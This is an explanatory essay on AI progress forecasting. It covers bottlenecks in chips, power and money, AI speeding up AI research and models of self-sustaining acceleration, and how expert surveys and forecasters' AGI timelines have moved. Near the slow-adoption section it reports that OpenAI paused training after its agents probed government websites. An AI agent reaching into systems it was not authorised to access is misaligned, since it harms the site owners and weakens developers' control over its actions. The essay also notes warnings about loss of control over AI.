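80,000 Hours reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips grows only about 20% a year. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI companies have made up the difference by using better chips and taking production away from phones, games consoles and ordinary computers. By 2030 they are on course to use a huge share of all chips and memory, leaving little production to divert from other products.

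Suppose AI now uses 10% of advanced chip production, which is a guess. Suppose also that total production, measured in computing power, grows 1.8-fold a year, from 20% more machines and chips that are 1.5 times as good. If AI's use grows 3.3-fold a year, it will take up all production in just under four years, around 2030. After that it can grow only 1.8-fold a year. Prices already show a shortage. The price of a given amount of computing power normally falls by about 30% a year, but renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more in mid-2026 than the previous December.

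Power capacity also takes time to build. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026 and should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, a thirtyfold increase in about three years. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite $85 billion in cancelled projects over three years, which is small next to the roughly $600 billion Wiblin expects the industry to invest in 2026 alone.

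Money may run short first. If investment starts at $600 billion in 2026 and keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the past rate given in the DeepMind report, it will reach about $23 trillion in 2030, roughly three quarters of current annual US output. Wiblin estimates that data centres costing $600 billion a year have to bring in about that much revenue each year, because chips wear out. He expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an annual rate of over $200 billion by the end of 2026.

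In a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI found that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck to continuing current trends in computing power, electricity and data to 2030. Genewein and colleagues think the pace might continue until at least the end of the decade, but think it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by then.

Much of the progress would continue even if spending stopped growing. Better chips and algorithms account for about 62% of the past growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. If the ECI rises with the logarithm of effective compute, it would then gain about 9 points a year, close to its rate before 2024, instead of 14. A model 28 points better than the best one in 2030 would take a little over three years to arrive instead of two.

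That calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year on computers that were hardly growing. Many past improvements paid off only at larger scale, and Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computation. If T is stuck at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it any further does nothing. They also suggest why reality might be kinder. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit ever larger computers because their computers kept getting larger. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

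### Research that gets harder

AI research has also needed more and more effort to keep the same pace. A researcher told Wiblin that some tasks that took a year during a machine-learning PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because people share code. Taken literally, that makes a researcher 365 times as productive on those tasks. Over a similar period, Anthropic and its competitors have hired far more people, with Anthropic's research team growing from tens to thousands. Yet progress has been roughly constant for much of this time, apart from the step up in 2024.

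If people needed enormous gains in productivity just to keep progress steady, forecasts in which AI takes over research must assume that it will bring further enormous gains to keep progress steady, and even larger ones to speed it up.

### Automating the routine work

AI can automate routine research and engineering first, because people can specify such work clearly and programs can often check it. Ordinary AI progress consists mostly of that work, so it could speed itself up without new ideas.

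Anthropic reports that Claude writes 80% of the code the company merges into its systems, and that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures measure the volume of code, not the speed of research, which involves a lot of other work. If writing code used to take 30% of a researcher's time and now takes none, research goes about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). Automating coding would double the speed only if coding had taken half the researcher's time.

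Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement. It looked at points where its researchers had to choose what to do next, and asked whether Claude would have chosen better. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But 80,000 Hours points out that Anthropic had picked cases in which it thought the human had gone in the wrong direction. Where the human seemed to have chosen well, AI had a better idea only 20% of the time. At rates of 64% and 20%, AI would choose better in most cases only if people went wrong in at least 68% of them. AI models also judged which choices were better, though they could see how each choice had turned out.

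Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and people tend to exaggerate how much AI helps them. In an influential METR experiment from early 2025, AI made experienced programmers slower.

Anthropic published its broadest figure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. By its measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Because the company published only the totals, outsiders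 can't check whether Claude leads the work that determines how fast research goes or mostly the routine tasks around it. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, but say they don't know what share of spending it represents. The increase would be a major change in how the company does research if the share rose from 0.1% to 10%, but would hardly matter if it rose from 0.001% to 0.1%.

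The ECI rose no faster between August 2025 and June 2026, when companies handed much of their coding to AI, than it had in the year before. If AI had already doubled the speed of AI research, the models should have improved faster, though a large contribution from AI could be hidden if research was getting harder at the same rate. The best evidence that AI has sped up research is the 1.7-fold increase that Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's November report on Anthropic. That estimate is less than a doubling and too recent to show whether the gain will last.

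METR also tested how much research AI agents can do alone by letting one spend money on speeding up NanoGPT training, the task in the speedrun contest. The agent found cheap improvements quickly, but its gains levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Returns diminished much more slowly for human contributors, whose work costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agent's result comes from a single run, but it fits what Cunningham and colleagues call an apple-picking model of research, in which AI soon finds the easy improvements and then gains little from further searching.

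### When progress would speed itself up

A feedback loop need not produce acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI speeding up its own progress with no growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. In their baseline model, progress accelerates if

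ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

where A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the amount by which it improves in a given time, and C is AI capability. The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is usually below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. The second term is the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make more capable models (ε(C, A)) and more capable models find more improvements (ε(Ȧ, C)).

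In an example with invented numbers, the direct effect is 0.5, ε(C, A) is 0.6 and ε(Ȧ, C) is 0.5. The total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so when efficiency doubles, improvements arrive 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times as fast. But the next doubling needs twice as much improvement, so if the first one took 12 months, the next takes almost 14. If AI becomes more useful in research and ε(Ȧ, C) rises to 1, the total is 1.1 and the next doubling takes about 11 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, but each doubling is quicker than the last only in the second case, where the total is above 1.

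To apply this to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition so that the product of three numbers must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both grown about threefold a year, so the researchers set this number at 1. The second is the number of ECI points gained for each e-fold rise in efficiency. They put it at 6.5, assuming it equals the gain from an e-fold rise in computation. The third is how much each ECI point adds to research productivity. For the product to exceed 1, each point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

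They then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. If AI made researchers no more productive then and makes them four times as productive now, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. That is below the 15% threshold, so they conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required AI to make researchers more than nine times as productive.

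The 9% is an average, however, and only the value of the next point matters now. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain is twofold, the same assumption gives only 9%. The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving.

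| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | over 40% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for all of training, the estimated 9% would already be enough. So the finding that the loop is too weak depends on using the threefold figure. (The table keeps the growth of research effort at threefold. If AI labour has made that effort grow faster, the threshold is higher.)

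### Growth spurts

Progress could also start to speed itself up and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two sub-algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. If a training run needs both and their costs add up, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose an algorithm has two sub-algorithms that each account for half its cost, and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes the second twice as efficient, the whole becomes 33% more efficient. Doubling the second's efficiency again adds 20%, and a third doubling adds 11%. Even if AI makes it a hundred times as efficient, the whole becomes slightly less than twice as efficient, because the first sub-algorithm now accounts for nearly all the cost. Progress then slows to the speed at which people improve the first. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most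 double its speed.

They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and least with designing new architectures. People would then still do the kind of research that produced the transformer.

For the same reason, accelerating algorithmic progress need not bring general AI. The loop requires only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms. Broader abilities could lag, for instance because there is too little data on messy work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, but they also think a narrow system might discover something like a method for learning from far fewer examples. Such a method could be the missing idea, and it would have come from ordinary progress in automating research.

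### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power).

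AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people still limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks but has no more computing power to do them with, so the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and one for capability, and both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient and AI companies' staff has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. His capability return is 3.45. He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since he chose the ranges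 to cover the published estimates and the data are poor. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

His capability figure may be too high. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, but METR found that GPT-5 failed some tasks well within its horizon and solved others beyond it. Given his estimate of how research time divides between short and long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work that still required people. At his doubling time of 131 days, six months of progress should automate about 72% of it. By Anthropic's measure, the share of work that Claude didn't lead fell only from about 99% to 74% between February and August 2026, a reduction of a quarter. If capability grew that slowly, the return would be about 0.8 instead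 of 3.45, and the acceleration would fail. The comparison is rough, because Claude may be able to lead work that nobody has yet given it.

The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Wiblin thinks the supply of chips could become what limits progress if a company automated all its staff, and Cunningham and colleagues list this limit among the main reasons to doubt an acceleration. But Tadepalli also doesn't allow for AI that chooses research directions better than any human, or for research that needs no people at all, and either could strengthen the loop.

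Tadepalli's paper and the one by Cunningham and colleagues both put AI near the threshold for an explosion, and both results depend heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, which is poorly known. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. AI companies could settle much of this uncertainty by publishing how much computation their recent models needed.

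### Slow adoption

AI could also keep improving quickly while most of the economy changes little. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a "normal technology", one whose gains come gradually and spread slowly. A hospital can buy a new model on the day it comes out, but may need years to change its records, training and rules on liability. Genewein and colleagues see a real possibility that even general AI would follow this pattern. Its effects might then be no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and might come slowly enough for societies to adapt.

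Firms' reports fit this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

One reply is that customers are adopting AI very fast by historical standards. In the first half of 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annual rate of 700%, according to 80,000 Hours, and Anthropic probably charges more than twice what it costs to run its models. People seldom spend tens of billions of dollars on something they can't use. But revenue of a little over $50 billion a year is about 0.05% of the world economy, so it can grow this fast while nine in ten executives see no effect.

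Slow adoption in other industries need not slow AI research. AI companies can use a new model themselves before anyone else has it, and they don't have to wait for hospitals to adopt it before they build the next one. But they do need customers to help pay for their chips. If adoption stalled, investors might stop spending, and progress would slow even though the methods still worked.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company had stopped training its newest models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The pace of progress therefore depends partly on developers' choices, and a forecaster who sees a slow year should check for pauses before concluding that known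 methods have stopped producing gains.

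## How expert opinion has moved

AI researchers now expect general AI much sooner than they did ten years ago. New evidence caused some of that change, but forecasts also depend heavily on the wording of the question, and they have sometimes swung back and forth while AI improved steadily.

### Five to ten per cent of the way

Robin Hanson, an economist, worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. The most impressive system he saw at an AI conference in August 2012 wrote sentences about short videos, and judges rated about 27% of the sentences as true. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the part of AI he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. Over the next five years he asked other experts the same question. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing, and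 Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping.

If twenty years of work cover 5% to 10% of the distance, the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years at the same rate, which leaves 180 to 380 years to go. In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, Asya Bergal applied this method to all of Hanson's answers and got a median date of 2392.

General AI could still take that long, but the method has already failed for language. At a steady rate, Cardie's 20% implies human-level language processing around 2093. Henry Kautz told Hanson 10% in 2016, which implies a date near the end of the 22nd century. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and language models now translate and summarise about as well as most people.

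The main mistake was to assume a constant rate. If the pace instead doubled every decade (an invented figure), and the first twenty years covered 5%, then the first decade covered 1.7% and the second 3.3%. The next four decades would cover 6.7%, 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3%, a total of 100%, so the remaining 95% would take a little under forty years instead of 380. Kautz told Hanson that language research had sped up noticeably in the previous five years, but the extrapolation uses only his percentage.

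The method also treats each subfield as if it advanced alone. Deep learning improved vision, speech and translation at the same time, and a researcher who looked only at one subfield's past methods had little chance of predicting that.

In 2016 AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers, and 67% said progress in their area was accelerating. Their answers implied human-level AI by 2056, but the result depended on how long people had worked in the field. The answers of researchers with less than ten years' experience implied a median wait of 24 years from 2020, while those of the eight with at least twenty years' experience implied 142 years. Bergal suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, or that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Someone who joined the field in 2012, the year of AlexNet, would have seen only the years of fast progress.

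Grace (2015) pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that researchers asked directly for a date expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, roughly a tenth of the wait implied by the answers Hanson collected. Hanson's experts may never have expected a wait of centuries, since that figure came from extrapolating their answers.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers four times when AI might reach certain capabilities. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when machines could do every occupation.

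| Survey carried out | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | authors at two conferences | 2061 | much later |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first two dates for tasks come from Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. (The later paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, calls 2047 a shift of 13 years, which would make the 2022 figure 2060.)

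Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for tasks moved by only two years, although the transformer and GPT-3 appeared in that time. Either researchers had expected such progress, or they didn't think it brought general AI any closer. The date then moved by 12 or 13 years in what AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months", during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

OpenAI had published the method behind ChatGPT, training on people's ratings of answers, before the researchers replied in 2022. Some of the shift was probably a delayed reaction to ordinary progress, once they could try the results for themselves. GPT-4 may also have been better than they expected, which would have been a good reason to change their forecasts. The medians don't show how much of the shift each explanation accounts for.

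Some of the change may also have come from asking different people. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that its questions were almost identical to those of 2016 and that both surveys went to authors at the same two conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added four more venues. Zhang and colleagues used a better design for an earlier period in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They resurveyed people from the 2016 survey three years later and compared 49 individuals' old and new answers, so a new sample can't explain any change in those forecasts.

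The forecast date moved by another five years in the latest survey. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. OpenAI had released o1 three months before the survey, and reasoning models may explain part of the shift, but this can't be confirmed from the medians.

AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, about 21 months after collecting them. The respondents hadn't seen GPT-5 or the coding agents of late 2025, so the 2042 date is a poor guide to what researchers think now. The sample probably also contains too few people from frontier companies, which publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts found its respondents.

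### Tasks, occupations and other wordings

In 2023, the date experts gave for occupations was 69 years later than the date they gave for tasks. In 2024, it was 56 years later. The date for tasks has moved by only 19 years since the surveys began. Comparing one survey's date for tasks with another's date for occupations would therefore suggest a far larger change in opinion than has ever occurred.

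The gap is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were asked only when machines "could be built" to do each occupation, so anyone who followed the wording wouldn't have allowed extra time for adoption. People may still think of robots, regulations and reluctant customers when they picture a surgeon or a lorry driver. Portfolio.hu reports that AI Impacts' own researchers don't know why the gap is so large.

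People give different forecasts for the same milestone depending on whether they are asked for a number of years or a probability. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half its respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to reach a given probability, and the other half how likely the milestone was within a given number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. Among respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of automating all tasks, the median answer was 20 years. Among those asked for a probability, the median was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. This 20-year difference is larger than the shift in the published median between 2022 and 2024.

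To get that published median, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves' probabilities for every year, and takes the year in which the average passes 50%. The fit can be poor. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried a more flexible curve, which hardly changed the overall result. Combining the questions about tasks and occupations made a much bigger difference. With that change, and using the median probability instead of the average, he got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

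Few people hear about the 2073 estimate. Adamczewski found that the date for tasks has been reported much more widely than the date for occupations, so public discussion makes researchers look more confident of early general AI than their combined answers do. Researchers also disagree a great deal. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

### What "scaling up" leaves out

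We can't tell from these dates whether researchers think an idea is missing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked a more relevant question in its 2025 survey: how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

On a strict reading, "scaling up current approaches" means only adding more chips and data, which leaves out ordinary progress in training methods, reasoning and tools. A researcher who expected all of these together to produce general AI could still have answered "very unlikely" to the survey's question about scaling. The word "current" also limits the question to methods that existed at the time of the survey. Someone who said in 2020 that scaling up GPT-3 alone would never produce today's coding agents may well have been right, even though developers built those agents mostly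 through ordinary progress.

The 76% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of respondents who thought general AI required a new idea. It also does not indicate how soon they expected general AI, since a respondent could hold that view and still think somebody would find the idea within five years.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. But 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. The two majorities must overlap by at least 19 people, who said both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it was at most five years away.

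The 66% looks less surprising given that the poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. That is a lower bar than doing nearly all cognitive work, and 22.3% of respondents thought AI had already reached it. The figures of 76% in 2025 and 52% in this poll don't establish that support for the missing-idea view has fallen, because the questions were different. With 103 respondents, the poll also has a margin of error of about ten points either way, even if the sample was random.

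A remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman in March 2026 could be misread in a similar way. He said he would bet that there was another architecture to find, as big an improvement on the transformer as the transformer was on the LSTM, and suggested using AI to look for it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as a retreat from Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that people now knew how to build AGI. He groups it with signs that other technology executives are losing faith in pure scaling, including Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI was "not built right" and Mark Zuckerberg's delay of Meta's latest model.

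Altman claimed less than the headline suggests. He said a better architecture probably exists, which doesn't mean AGI is impossible without one. A few years of growth in effective compute could match a gain as large as the transformer's, so he may be betting only that a new architecture would bring AGI sooner. He also expects today's models to help find the architecture, in which case ordinary progress would contribute to the breakthrough. Marcus does have a point about the change of tone, because someone who already knows how to build AGI has less need to look for a "mega breakthrough".

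Marcus's other examples, a badly built company and a late model, are weaker because both can happen in industries whose methods work well. He adds that, as he predicted, scaling hasn't led to AGI. But people who think known methods will eventually be enough would also have expected no AGI by March 2026, unless they thought it would come very early.

### Panels, forecasting sites and company staff

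The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. If AGI does arrive by 2100, the experts' median date is 2050, and the median for superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) is 2047. Without that condition, the experts' median is later than 2050, because they leave a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century.

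Based on recent benchmark results, the institute thinks its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress. People who have underestimated progress on benchmarks may also be overestimating how long general AI will take. But companies train models towards benchmarks, so an expert could badly underestimate next year's scores and still be right about when general AI will arrive.

Members of the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the panel's forecasts, according to Portfolio.hu. The experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. The median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

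Anthropic's staff are among the most optimistic groups surveyed about AI progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of them expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of them also think that by then AI could handle four fifths or more of what they do now in their jobs, a view that only 5% of American workers hold about their own.

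Anthropic's employees may know something that other people don't, since they use new models before anyone else. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for suitable tasks to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. But many Anthropic employees write software, which AI does particularly well, and people who expect AI to be enormously important are more likely to take a job there. A survey at one date can't separate what they learned at the company from what they believed when they joined.

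On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the forecast date for the first general AI system moved later between 2025 and July 2026, when it stood at October 2032. To qualify, a system must be able to assemble a model car, among other tasks, so better coding agents bring the date closer only if robots improve too. The forecast could therefore move later even as excitement grew among programmers over the same months.

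Forecast dates also tend to slip as time passes. Suppose a group gives general AI a 10% chance of arriving in each future year. The median wait is then about six and a half years. If a year goes by without general AI and the group keeps its 10% estimate, the median wait is unchanged, so the forecast date moves a year later. This can happen without any disappointing news, and without the group becoming more pessimistic about AI.

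In 2025 the AI Futures Project also moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. But the first change came mostly from correcting mistakes in the model, so a chart of the dates would exaggerate how much the forecasters changed their minds about AI.

### Changes of mind in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive moved later during 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed people and early agents were too unreliable to use, then moved earlier again within a few months. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours was about to publish an explanation of why people had become more pessimistic when the mood reversed.

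The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at almost the same rate before and after GPT-5, so anyone forecasting from it alone would have had almost no reason to lengthen their timelines in 2025 or shorten them in 2026. Much of the swing therefore looks like a change in mood, and Wiblin himself says that feelings about AI have jumped around since 2021, somewhat independently of the technology.

Some ordinary progress did give experts good reason to change their forecasts. Greenblatt had thought a big jump plausible in 2025, so he was right to lower his probability when it didn't come. People who had thought agents would need a new kind of memory or a hundredfold gain in reliability were also right to reconsider when agents became useful without either. A steadily rising index can't show when a model becomes reliable enough for someone to hand it a whole project.

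Andrej Karpathy sharply reversed his view of coding agents in late 2025, but he was writing about programming and gave no new date for AGI. A person can think that agents have transformed programming and still expect general AI to take ten years if they still see other obstacles.

Paul Christiano gave a reason more closely tied to his earlier forecasts. In a March 2026 statement quoted by 80,000 Hours, he wrote that the world was "around the 90th percentile" of the timelines he had given in 2019 and 2021. He apparently meant that he had given progress this fast only about a 10% chance. Because he hadn't expected such fast progress, seeing it could in principle change his mind a great deal.

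He also wrote that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI arriving soon. He described forecasters as "flying blind" and considered timelines of one to four years consistent with existing trends, which is a weaker claim than saying the trends point to those dates. Models used to fail at tasks lasting more than a few hours, which was good evidence against general AI arriving soon. The best models now complete most of METR's tasks, so the test no longer provides that evidence. Losing it should raise the probability of an early date, but only back to what Christiano would have thought without it.

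By September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). That judgement about danger doesn't require general AI to be likely soon, since somebody could put the chance at 5% and still call the risk meaningful.

These changes of mind can sound overly dramatic because people usually quote a single date. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His main reason for the early dates is ordinary progress, since he expects the trend in METR's time horizons to reach human level near the start of that range. He considers later dates possible because AI might run short of computing power around 2028, or might need a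 kind of learning that written notes can't replace. He also assigns some probability to dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

The middle half of Alexander's forecast spans 18 years, almost as much as AI Impacts' date for tasks has moved since 2016. If he changed his median by a year or two after an impressive release, the new range would still include most of the old one.

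### Wiblin's list

Wiblin went through the evidence from the first half of 2026 and said how each piece affected his forecast. He recorded the result on 3 July.

| Evidence | Effect on his AGI date |
|---|---|
| Very useful agents arrived about a year before he expected | sooner |
| AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected | sooner |
| Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research | sooner |
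| Mythos put AI about three months ahead of the trend | sooner |
| Longer reasoning turned out to be cheaper than he had thought | sooner |
| METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months | none |
| An OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry | unclear |
| AI stayed bad at messy, real-world work | later |

The time horizon impressed Wiblin but did not change his forecast, because he had already assumed the trend would continue.

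The geometry result was harder to judge. He already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics, where a program can check many of the answers, and was a little surprised that it hadn't achieved more by then. OpenAI also hadn't revealed how much computing power it had used on open problems before it solved this one, and one success in ten attempts would be far more impressive than one in ten thousand.

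Anthropic's revenue influenced Wiblin more. It had been growing at a rate that would multiply it 85-fold in a year. At that rate it would equal world GDP in early 2028, though Wiblin doesn't treat this as a serious forecast. He takes the revenue as evidence that people get real value from AI and that investors will keep paying for chips. This makes fast ordinary progress more likely to continue, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such progress can reach general AI, because a company can make a fortune from a system that is good at only one thing.

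Several of the developments that brought Wiblin's date forward also overlap. Better coding agents account for much of the revenue, and Anthropic's staff use the same kind of agents in their research. Anyone who shortened their forecast separately for the agents, the revenue and the faster research would count part of the same improvement three times. Wiblin doesn't say how much weight he gave each, so readers can't tell whether he allowed for the overlap.

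In the item about reasoning costs, he corrected his own mistake. In January he had argued that more than half of AI's gains during 2025 might have come from letting models use more computation on each question. If that continued, AI would eventually cost more than a person for the same job. Redwood Research then analysed METR's tasks and found that the cost of a successful AI attempt had stayed at about 3% of what a person would cost. Models now write hundreds or thousands of times as much reasoning as they did several years ago, but mostly because people give them bigger tasks, which would also take a human longer.

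If a model costs 3% as much as a person, a company could let it think about thirty times as long without paying more than it would for the person. Wiblin expects this to produce at most a single jump in performance, possibly a small one, because both people and models gain less and less from thinking longer about the same problem. He also notes that the 3% figure comes from one analysis of one set of tasks.

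Only AI's performance on messy work led him to move his date later. Besides the shop and the café run by AI, he looked at the AI Village, a project that gives several models real jobs such as organising events. The models raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise and got 23 people to come to an event in a San Francisco park. This was an improvement on earlier models, which had completely lost track of what they were doing, but the newer ones still spent too much time planning and too little acting on their plans.

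Overall, Wiblin shortened his timeline to AGI by about a year, which he thought was fairly typical of the people he reads. In January he would have been shocked by full automation of AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028 and found it plausible in 2029 or 2030. By July he would have been shocked by it in 2026, could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He still saw a very real chance that getting there would take until the mid-2030s, partly because current methods might never produce some essential ability.

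A one-year change is small compared with the 56 years between the survey dates for tasks and occupations, and smaller than the reaction to the agents in December might suggest. Wiblin made his list before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and METR's report on the pace at Anthropic, which would probably have brought his date forward again. The list also predates the Stockholm café's bad autumn, which would have been more evidence that AI still struggles with messy work.
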